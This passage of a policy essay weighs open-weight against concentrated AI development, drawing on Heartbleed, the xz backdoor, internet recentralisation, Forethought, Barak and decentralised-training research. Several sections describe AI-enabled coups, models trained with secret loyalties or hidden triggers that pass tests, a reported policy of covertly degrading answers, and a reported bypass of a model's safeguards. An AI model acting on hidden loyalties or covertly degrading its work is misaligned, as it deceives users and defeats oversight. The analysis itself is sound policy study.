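Raymond also coined the slogan "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read the code, someone will quickly spot and fix any fault. Two security failures help show how far this is true.

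Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A doctoral student had written a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. But the code never checked that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was thousands of letters long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

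One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the code and missed the mistake. The flawed version was released in March 2012, and the flaw remained for just over two years, until a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it in spring 2014. By then it affected about half a million secure web servers, or about 17% of the total.

Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, but OpenSSL was receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations, too little to pay for much review. In the month the flaw was discovered, programmers at OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, forked OpenSSL and began cleaning it up as LibreSSL. They didn't need anyone's permission, which is a clear advantage of open code. But the code also needed paid experts, and after the discovery a Linux Foundation initiative agreed to pay for two full-time developers.

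The xz case was a deliberate attack. XZ Utils is a set of programs that compresses files on many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of its maintainer, then added a backdoor in February 2024. It would have let anyone with a secret key run commands remotely on affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who didn't work on xz, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and made the backdoor public on 29 March, about five weeks after it first appeared in a release. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the affected code.

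Openness helped the attacker here, because a stranger could become a trusted contributor, but it also let Freund inspect the software himself. The same delay in a closed program would have been much harder for him to trace, and he might have had to rely on the company to investigate. Still, the defence depended heavily on one curious person noticing a half-second delay.

The xz backdoor is especially relevant to AI because of where it was hidden. Jia Tan put the harmful code inside binary test files, which people don't normally read, and put the script that activated it in the release package but not in the public code repository. A model's weights are almost entirely unreadable in the same way. If someone trained a hidden trigger into an open model, a user might notice strange behaviour, as Freund did, but could not trace it to a few lines of code.

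Two famous failures aren't enough to judge whether open software is less secure than closed software overall. A fair count of flaws is difficult because owners of closed software can fix many of them without telling anyone. The two cases do show that public code can contain a serious flaw for years, and that outsiders can find and repair flaws the original developers missed.

Heartbleed also shows that having several independently built systems can matter more than having open ones. Other programs for encrypting web traffic, including Microsoft's closed one, were unaffected because the mistake was in OpenSSL, not in the protocol they all followed. Thousands of fine-tuned versions of one open model might look diverse and still share a flaw from the original, just as half a million servers shared OpenSSL's.

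The comparison is most misleading about fixing flaws after release. OpenSSL published a fix on the day the Heartbleed bug became public, but it couldn't install the fix on other people's machines. More than 309,000 public web servers were still vulnerable in June 2014, and a search in July 2019 found about 91,000 vulnerable devices. Society has coped with old software that can't be recalled, but the owner of a vulnerable server is a likely victim and so has good reason to update it. Someone who uses an AI model to attack other people has no reason to install a safer version, and may have removed the safeguards from the old one.

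### How the internet concentrated again

The internet's protocols are still open, but a few companies now run many of the services people use every day. Nottingham calls a function centralised when one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from it. He argues that open standards may be necessary to prevent this but are not sufficient. This is his own view, not the agreed position of the engineers who set internet standards.

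Email was designed so that anyone could run a mail server, and anyone still can. But fighting junk mail has made servers much harder to run, so most people leave the job to a provider with the expertise. If a large provider decides that a small server's mail is junk, the small server's operator can do little about it. Chat also had an open protocol, XMPP, but many of the largest services that adopted it chose not to connect to others, which kept users within their own networks. On the web, big sites attracted more people because so many people already used them.

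Nottingham also points to web browsers. Anyone may build one from the published open standards, but the standards have become so complex that few can afford to. Similarly, he notes that people may have the right to fork an open-source project but lack the money to maintain the fork. Open-weight AI is in much the same position, because the licence permits many things that only a rich organisation can do, partly because computing is expensive.

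Open weights make it easier to switch providers than the big web platforms do. Several companies can host the same open model, so a customer who dislikes one host can move to another without leaving friends or followers behind. Nottingham considers this ability to switch a core check on centralisation. It protects customers against a bad host, but it doesn't give them any say in what the developer builds next.

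Nottingham's warning about blockchains applies directly to Goertzel's proposal. He notes that many cryptocurrencies have concentrated power in much the way Goertzel fears from large token holders, and that a blockchain's design can stay under central control even when its operation is decentralised. He also cites Ethereum, a large blockchain whose community changed how the whole system worked to reduce its environmental impact. Most people considered the change benign, but it still required central coordination. ASI Chain would also need someone to organise such changes.

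Goertzel's plan also differs from Linux in how much people would lose by leaving, which matters more than the choice of technology. Linux users are protected against bad leadership because they can fork the code and lose very little. Goertzel plans to make breakaway copies weaker to deter thieves, but this would also penalise honest members who wanted to leave a badly governed network. Leaving would be more like quitting a social media platform than forking Linux, since most of the value would stay behind.

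### The printing press and nuclear material

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction author who favours spreading AI widely, prefers an older comparison. In an interview republished on his own site as *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026), he says that AI is "more like the printing press or the Internet or the mobile phone" than like nuclear weapons. He read his interviewers a papal bull of 1501, in which Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils as well as useful books, and concluded that the Church had to control the presses. Naam thinks Alexander was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world. Sixteen years after the bull, Martin Luther's theses spread across Germany in print.

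The story is a good reason to distrust people who want to control a technology that threatens their power. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the technology is. A ruler with selfish motives may still be right about a danger, and a company that profits from releasing its models also has a selfish motive.

On the other side, Naam's interviewers describe safety thinkers as treating AI like enriched uranium, which states must keep under guard. Alexander's 2015 essay rests on a similar fear, using the example of an atomic bomb that anyone could build from car parts. The nuclear comparison captures how much harm a few people might do with a sufficiently capable system, and that nobody could undo it. It also fits how companies make frontier models today, because training them takes large data centres, just as enriching uranium takes large plants that inspectors can find.

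AI resembles uranium while it is being made, but the likeness ends once a developer publishes the weights. A kilogram of uranium can only be in one place, so inspectors can weigh it and notice if some goes missing. Published weights are more like the text of a book, which a million people can have at once. Controls modelled on nuclear inspections could therefore make sense for the data centres, but they would do very little about copies already on people's computers.

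Both comparisons leave out that an AI system can act. An AI agent can carry out many of the steps in a computer break-in itself, whereas harmful printed works, such as the manuals that spread witch-hunting, needed people to read them and act on them, which left societies more time to respond. Unlike a bomb, an AI system can also help to build better AI systems.

Naam accepts that the comparison has a limit. When his interviewers asked what evidence would change his mind, he said he would reconsider if he really believed "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". He and those who compare AI to uranium could therefore agree about the history of printing and still disagree about release, because they estimate the harm a single copy could do differently.

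## Would wide release keep power from concentrating?

Naam's condition is about the harm that one copy of a model could do on its own. Many supporters of wide release worry more that one government or company could keep the best AI to itself, leaving nobody else able to resist it.

### Why AI could make power permanent

Until now, no ruler could run a country alone. A president who refuses to leave after losing an election needs soldiers to obey him, officials to keep paying the soldiers, and engineers to keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Rulers have also depended on ordinary people's work, which gave them some reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), an essay in favour of concentrated control, also attributes past balances of power largely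 to this dependence. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.)

If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever controls the systems no longer needs those people's consent. If machines also produce most of the wealth, the ruler no longer needs taxpayers. This is a forecast, since no government runs its army or ministries on AI alone. But AI could help plotters long before it replaces everyone, because smaller plots are easier to keep secret. Suppose each person involved independently has a 1% chance of informing on the others. A plot with 500 people has a less than 1% chance of staying secret (0.99^500). With 20 people and AI doing the rest of the work, the chance is about 82%.

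Dictatorships often end because the dictator dies, his allies turn on him or a foreign army defeats him. AI soldiers and police wouldn't grow old, and they wouldn't change sides unless someone retrained them. A large enough lead in AI, which researchers call a decisive strategic advantage, would also protect a regime from foreign armies. The regime might still fall if its AI malfunctioned or the ruler's heirs fought each other, but its subjects would have lost most of the usual ways to bring it down.

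A coup that relies on AI could start inside a government or a laboratory. A head of state could order that the army's AI systems obey him personally, regardless of the law. A developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, so that it behaves normally for years, passes ordinary tests, and then helps that person seize power. Or the leaders of a laboratory could keep their most capable model for themselves and use it to plan the takeover and break into other people's computers. The plotters would also face a risk, since they would have few people to check whether the AI was really loyal to them.

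Wide release would weaken a plot that relies on exclusive access to advanced AI, provided that other people's models are nearly as good as the plotters'. It would help somewhat against secret loyalties, because outsiders could test the released model. But an army might use an unpublished version, and testers could miss a hidden trigger. Open weights would do almost nothing to stop a president from ordering military AI to obey him. Preventing that would take laws about which orders such systems must refuse, and people able to check that the systems comply.

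Some people object to concentrated control even if nobody abuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not living under another's arbitrary power, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Likewise, if one company or state had a monopoly on superintelligence, everyone else would depend on its goodwill, even if it treated them generously.

### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what would change if the West merged its AGI efforts. It compares one project with several and does not assume that any project would publish its model weights, so its findings apply more directly to the number of developers than to open release.

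A single project would have no Western rival to race against. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams within one project can still race each other and governments could regulate several projects. Rivals also have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research, if only to seem more responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Merging all Western computing power could speed up American development and lengthen the American lead. A longer lead would make it easier to slow down later, since a project a year ahead can spend three months on safety tests without losing first place. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold America back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow a merged project. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to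 beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The single project would have more resources, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, because companies sell their best products quickly and cheaply mainly to keep up with competitors. Everyone else would then have weaker AI. The project would also be closer to the US government, which has one president and limited attention to divide among projects.

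The government could reduce these problems in a single project by letting many companies fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project from buying advertising or investing in the media. But Forethought points out that these limits would be matters of policy. The people running a monopoly could drop them once they had enough power, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive.

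A single merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on security. But it would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller projects combined. Forethought concludes that most thieves would find it harder to steal the model weights from a single project, but that China might not, because it is very capable and highly motivated.

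Forethought thinks it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It calls the work a rough research note and lists several ways it could be wrong, including that only a single project might be secure enough. It also puts the chance of disaster from AI escaping human control below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and has not modelled how that risk trades off against the risk of dictatorship. A reader who thinks loss of control is much more likely could accept the rest of the argument and still favour a single project. Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen.

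It does not accept that a merger is inevitable. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to build and customers will pay $250 billion for it. Two projects that split the market equally would each take in $125 billion and make a profit, while three would each take in about $83 billion and lose money. High costs therefore limit the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. This calculation assumes that customers pay the same total however many sellers there are, but competitors usually cut prices, so fewer projects might survive than it suggests.

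### The argument from checks and balances

Two essays from 2026 are about who can use advanced AI, rather than how many laboratories make it. In one of them, *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-behaved AI. Barak is a computer scientist who works on AI safety and has posts at Harvard and OpenAI, but the essay gives only his own views. He compares today's AI with the computers of the 1960s, which were large, expensive and unpopular on the left because of their links to the military. A group of hobbyists wanted small, cheap machines that individuals could own, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

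Barak accepts that danger can be a real reason for control, but he distrusts how governments use that reason. There were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency did face terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but Barak thinks Americans gave up too much freedom in both cases. He credits the country's success to checks and balances, noting that its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses.

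Barak also concedes the main weakness of his comparison, which is that computers became smaller and cheaper, whereas the leading AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres. He replies that people can still choose how to balance efficiency, safety and individual freedom. That is true, but the hobbyists of the 1970s had falling prices as well as good intentions. He says that builders should make the distribution of power part of AI from the start, but he does not describe how.

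In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, proposes an institution. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most capable models only if a few companies let them. His example is an Anthropic policy under which the company could make a model's answers worse, without telling the user, when someone appeared to be using it to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to a company assuming it had the right to make such a decision.

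He wants public and private funders to create a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power for scientists from many universities and companies to work at the frontier. He takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and does not argue for openness at any cost. But he argues that more researchers should study such dangers, because safety comes from finding and correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because although researchers in both fields share findings widely, regulators decide which drugs and aircraft people may use.

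Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski admits the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets. He hopes having less money would push its researchers towards new methods. The commons might therefore be better at checking the leading laboratories than at matching them. Somebody would also have to decide which scientists get its scarce computing time, so scientists would still need permission, though a public body might have to give reasons for refusing it.

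### Weights without data centres

The most serious objection is that publishing weights doesn't give anyone the machines to run them. Suppose one server running an open model can do the work of one analyst. With the same model, a campaign group with ten servers gets ten analysts, and a company with 100,000 servers gets 100,000. Before AI, the company would have had to hire 100,000 people, any of whom could have refused an order or leaked a document. Open weights make AI workers available to everyone, but they don't restore that check on whoever has the most computers.

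Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) applies the objection to the July 2026 open letter for open weights. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed the letter at first, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. They included Nvidia, which leads the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the cloud computing market. All four can earn more when more people run AI models, whoever made them. A customer who switches from a closed model to an open one depends less on the developer, but much of what the customer spends may still go to these companies.

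Truthout also points out that open models can help governments and employers watch people. A ministry with millions of personal files and a large data centre can adapt an open model to search those files, while the people those files describe may have only laptops. If the ministry misused the model, no developer could withdraw it. Making AI impossible to switch off therefore has the drawback of protecting oppressive users too.

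Restricting AI would not necessarily spread power either. Four days after the letter for open weights, employees of frontier laboratories organised another, which drew more than 1,300 signatures and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Truthout warns that the few companies building frontier systems could become indispensable to the people writing the rules, and notes that neither letter would change who owns those companies. Its criticism is strongest against the claim that open weights alone make AI democratic. Truthout does not show that closed models would be better, and it acknowledges that open models can give organisations in poorer countries some independence.

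Earlier open technology did not prevent concentration. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, observes that a small number of companies came to dominate technology while open-source software was in wide use. It adds that investing in open models can be profitable in ways that concentrate the market further. A company might release a model for free and make its money from the cloud service most people use to run it. The internet's return to a few large services followed a similar pattern.

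Supporters can reply that users of an open model can at least switch hosts. That helps a business looking for a better price more than it helps a population facing its own government, which may be able to give orders to every data centre in the country.

Wide release also depends on a few well-funded companies, which make the best open models and can stop releasing them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives two examples. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that its original thinking about openness had been wrong. Mistral, a French company, launched in 2023 as an open-source laboratory but kept the weights of Mistral Large private in early 2024. Both companies have since published weights for other models, but users can't count on either to continue, because each decides according to what suits it at the time.

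A company that stops publishing its models cannot take back the ones it has already released, but those models fall behind. If every company stopped publishing today and the frontier kept moving, the six-month gap that Alexander estimates would grow to about eighteen months after a year, unless outsiders could train something better themselves. A continuing supply of new models is therefore a stronger safeguard against a future monopoly than the models already published.

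### Would wide access last?

Even a continuing supply might not be enough once AI does most AI research. A project with more computers could then run more AI researchers and so improve its AI faster. Suppose two projects start with equally capable AI, but one has ten times the computing power, so its AI's capability grows by 10% a month while the other's grows by 1%. After two years, the larger project's AI is almost eight times as capable as the smaller one's. Real research may not work this way, since discoveries can get harder as the easy ones run out. The smaller project can also catch up by copying published work, though the larger one has less reason to publish as its lead becomes more valuable.

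Forethought suggests requiring the leading AI project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts improvements in method as well as raw computing power. The rule would limit the leader's advantage without requiring anyone to release weights to the general public. But the government would have to be strong enough to enforce it on the most powerful company in the world, and willing to do so even if the government is that company's main customer.

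The essay defending concentrated control describes advanced AI as "a gun that can turn into a nuke", because an owner could use it to invent weapons or build still better AI. Past balances of power lasted partly because nobody could create new kinds of power so quickly. If many people had such systems, the first to strike might win, and the most ruthless would hesitate least. In an earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the same author thought that a handful of governments with their own superintelligences could survive for a while, "but not indefinitely".

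Someone might prevent this by watching every data centre and factory for signs of a dangerous project, but they would then have the concentrated power that wide access was meant to prevent. The same problem arises if one trusted leader keeps a much stronger AI to stop attacks by everyone else, because the leader could also use that AI to attack them. Encryption might let many parties share the surveillance without any of them being able to abuse it, but no one has shown how to do this on the scale required.

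This is a good challenge to Barak, who wants power to be distributed but does not explain what would keep it distributed. The challenge depends on AI being able to give one owner a sudden, decisive advantage. If progress is slower, or if an attacker still needs years to build factories and weapons, other people have time to notice and respond.

### The case for putting a few people in charge

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that control by one person or a small group may be the least bad option. Its author expects the first AGIs to follow instructions from particular people, who would therefore gain enormous power. He also argues that most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm. A ruler with superintelligence could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, so even slight goodwill would be enough for him to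 do it. Finally, he thinks secure power "probably purifies", because a ruler with no rivals to fear, an honest AI adviser and centuries to reflect would gradually become a better person.

He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%, but stresses that he is unsure of both. He would rather nobody built AGI until people understood it better, and he thinks a small group would be safer than one person. He thinks spreading today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer. His argument applies only to AI that could seize power, invent superweapons or quickly build other AI that could.

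The argument about generosity is the stronger of the two. Many rulers have hurt people to get something from them. Leopold II's agents brutalised the Congo for rubber, and Russian landowners profited from keeping their serfs poor. Incompetence has killed many more. The author describes a Soviet party official who promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled later production. A ruler with superintelligence would not need other people's labour and would have much better advice. The historical evidence is fairly thin, and the author says he learned about Russian serfdom entirely by asking two AI models.

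One reader commented that the author's examples only show powerful people harming others whenever they profit from it. The author replied that profit would no longer matter to someone who already had everything. But a ruler could still want things that machines can't produce more of, such as admiration, obedience or victory for his religion. These depend on what other people think and do, so a ruler who wants them has a reason to control people however rich he is. The essay lists forced admiration as a risk, but treats it as a fairly minor drawback in an otherwise good world.

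The claim that secure power improves people has much less support. The author argues that past rulers were cruel because they feared losing power. Critics of concentrated power say they were cruel because nobody could tell them they were wrong or make them stop. Most dictators were both frightened and unaccountable, so we can't tell from their record which made them cruel. A superintelligent ruler wouldn't have that fear, but would be less accountable than anyone in history.

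A better test would be to look at people who had secure control over others on a small scale. Staff in many twentieth-century children's homes had nearly complete power over the children and little reason to fear them, and public inquiries in several countries found widespread abuse. The author could answer that those staff were often overworked and poorly paid, unlike the ruler he describes. Still, the evidence gives little reason to expect people to become kinder when no one can resist them.

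The author also thinks powerful people are modestly worse than average, and accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. The first person to control a superintelligence would probably have won the fiercest competition in history. If that person turned out to be bad, nobody could vote him out or try again, which makes even a 5% chance of disaster very high. The author considers wide access more dangerous, but gives no matching estimate for it, so we can't tell from his figures which is worse.

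His disagreement with Barak is therefore mostly about future systems and when wide release should stop. The author expects governments and leading laboratories to make that decision, and they would gain power by making it early.

### What open weights do secure

In June 2026, a dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5 showed that its customers did not control their access to it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* explains that the company had no practical way to check millions of users' nationality at once, so it switched off Fable 5 for everyone, along with the more capable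 Mythos 5.

The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had discovered the method. Anthropic added safeguards that it said stopped the method about 99% of the time, reached an agreement with the government, and began restoring access on 1 July.

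Competition among laboratories would not have protected foreign customers from such an order, since the US government could have sent it to every American company. Someone running an open model on their own computer would have kept working. Customers who rent a computer to run one are less secure, because a government can give orders to the hosting company, but these customers can move the same weights to a host in another country. But if the method had been as dangerous as officials feared, only a closed model would have let them stop its use while the developer worked on a repair.

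Open weights also help keep prices down. A closed developer will lose some customers if an open model does the job nearly as well for less, which limits what it can charge. Companies that host the same open model also compete with one another on price. This competition only affects tasks that the open model can handle, and no competitor can charge much less than it pays for chips and electricity.

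Outsiders can also test an open model for bias or a hidden loyalty, whether or not the developer approves. Truthout notes that the operator of a closed service can hide its flaws from the public and monitor how people use it. Running an open model privately avoids that monitoring.

Users still need computers to benefit from wide release. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said the Fable 5 shutdown had affected customers in Britain and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He also pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

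## Can advanced AI be built without a few giant data centres?

To build a frontier model, developers have to buy thousands of chips and link them with cables far faster than an internet connection, which usually means putting them in one building. Few organisations can afford that. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of attempts to change this, still describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, as affordable only to the largest technology firms. If groups without data centres could train frontier models over the internet, decentralisation would apply to building AI as well as using it, and governments would find training harder to monitor.

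### Why training needs fast connections

During training, chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, and calculate a small change to every weight that would have reduced the error. They apply the changes, then repeat with the next batch. To share the work, a developer can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own part of the batch. To keep the copies identical, the groups exchange their changes after every step and all apply the average. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update one another several times a second.

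Each exchange covers the whole model. For a model with 10 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, the changes come to 20 gigabytes, or 160 billion bits. Sending them over a 100 Mbit/s internet line takes about 27 minutes, while a data centre can finish the same step in under a second. The research institute Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model of 671 billion weights this way, over home lines that upload 60 Mbit/s, would take about 5,000 years.

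Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide each copy among many chips, which must exchange results during every step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of these exchanges at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside one server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. By comparison, a 100 Mbit/s line carries 0.0125 gigabytes a second.

The chips also have to wait for one another, so a fault in one can stop the whole run. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. The owner of a data centre can replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy, but in a network of volunteers, a computer may drop out every few minutes.

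### Exchanging changes less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the traffic by letting each group of chips work alone for longer. Every group starts with the same weights, θ. It trains its own copy for H steps, usually 500, on its own share of the text, and sends nothing to the others. Each of the k groups then has slightly different weights, θ₁ to θₖ, and they average the differences:

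Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k

An outer update uses Δ to change the shared weights, and every group starts the next round from the updated weights. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two groups finish with 0.90 and 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15, so plain averaging would give 0.85. DiLoCo's outer update adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered this weight, the new value might be 0.82 instead.

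With one exchange every 500 steps, the 1,600 seconds in the earlier example average out to 3.2 seconds a step. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model of 150 million weights to a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. But the largest model in these tests had 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

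Working apart also makes training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI estimates, using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

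Later versions cut the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights in parts while training continues. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also removes most of the waiting by having a central program combine changes from whichever groups are ready. It matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent faults, it kept 88% of the computing time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips.

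### Dividing the model itself

In DiLoCo, every group still needs a full copy of the model. Training takes several times more memory than the weights alone, because the software keeps extra numbers for each weight. A home computer therefore can't help train a large model this way.

Agora, a system from the start-up Pluralis Research, gives each machine only some of the model's layers. The layers process text in order, so each machine passes its results to the next, and corrections travel back. Avraham and colleagues compress this traffic about a hundredfold to fit it through internet connections. They also say that no participant holds the complete weights, which is close to Goertzel's aim of a network that nobody can copy. Such a model would not be open-weight, since nobody could download it.

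*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) divides the work further. In Agora, an early layer can't learn until the later ones have sent back their corrections. BlockTrain removes this wait by having each machine train one block of layers on a separate task, without needing contact with the other blocks during training.

Each block learns to repair a damaged answer. The software represents the correct next piece of text as a list of numbers, e, and adds random noise, ε, of strength σ, which gives z = e + σε. The block receives z and the preceding text, and has to recover the correct answer. Different blocks train on different amounts of noise. If several machines train the same block, the system averages their changes. To write text, the finished model starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks in order, from the one trained on the most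 noise to the one trained on the least. Toth and Oprisa found that if σ was too small in training, blocks could read the answer from z and ignore the preceding text, and the model then failed when it had to start from pure noise.

BlockTrain has so far worked only on a small scale. Toth and Oprisa, who work for the company developing it, trained a three-block model to predict Wikipedia text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time. Its error score was 1.359, close to the score of about 1.32 for a similar model trained in the ordinary way, but this run used a single chip. In a much shorter run, three separate machines trained a model over the internet, and its error fell from 5.580 to 1.811 in twelve rounds. Because that run was so short, it shows that the machines can train a model together but not how good the model could eventually become.

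Splitting the model into more blocks also made it worse. After a short run, a twelve-layer model scored 2.196 when split into three blocks of four layers and 2.728 when split into twelve blocks of one layer (lower is better). The method is meant for small computers, but if each block of a very large model also has to be large, many home machines won't be able to train even one.

### What people have trained over the internet

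Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest training run of this kind. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data-centre equipment. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model. To keep the exchange short, they sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and carried what they left out over to later rounds. A validator program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and accepted up to 20 contributions a round. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, about 17 in an average round.

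The table compares Covenant-72B with three other models trained over the internet and with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre. A token is a word or part of a word. The computing figures assume six operations per weight per token, a common rule of thumb. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Tokens of text | Operations | Who could contribute | Quality |
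|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200 chips | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone with a suitable chip | Error close to that of a data-centre run |
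| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Meta only | 65.6% on MMLU |

In its developers' own evaluations, Covenant-72B slightly outscored Llama 2 on MMLU but did worse on several other tests. This is good evidence that strangers can train a competent model together, but Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so Covenant-72B is about three years behind the leading models.

Pluralis-8B is smaller but came closer to ordinary people pooling their computers. Agora trained it in 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the network processed text 63% as fast as a data centre.

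Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4, a leading model of that year, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Covenant-72B did not close this gap. The computing used for training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, and the computing used to train frontier models about fivefold. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

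Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last, and thinks training over the internet is unlikely to catch up this decade. Each of the largest data centres holds less than 2% of the world's chips, so there are plenty elsewhere, but somebody would have to persuade their owners to contribute. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have carried out about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI hardware would buy enough computing to reach the frontier of 2025. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training network of that size would need a similar way to reward its own.

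### One company's sites or many strangers' machines

These techniques also help the companies that already lead. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several of its own sites, from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute computers without a central coordinator. Other writers use "decentralised" for both, which makes progress by large companies look like progress towards shared control.

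The main reason for a company to spread training across several sites is that one place may not be able to supply several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites, each near a power station with spare capacity, linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The run would use about 100 times as much computing as Grok 4's. The sites would exchange model updates after every step, so they would need private links about 60 million times as fast as a 100 Mbit/s line. This network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large site wherever they can get enough power.

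With DiLoCo's successors, a company can use much slower links. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The training was spread out, but Google still decided everything about the model. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any useful technique quickly and keep their lead, since they will still have far more chips. Better methods could therefore help volunteers train larger models without bringing them any closer to the largest companies.

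### Running a finished model

Running a model is easier than training one. The weights no longer change, so organisations with copies of the same model can each run their own without exchanging anything, as long as their computers have enough memory.

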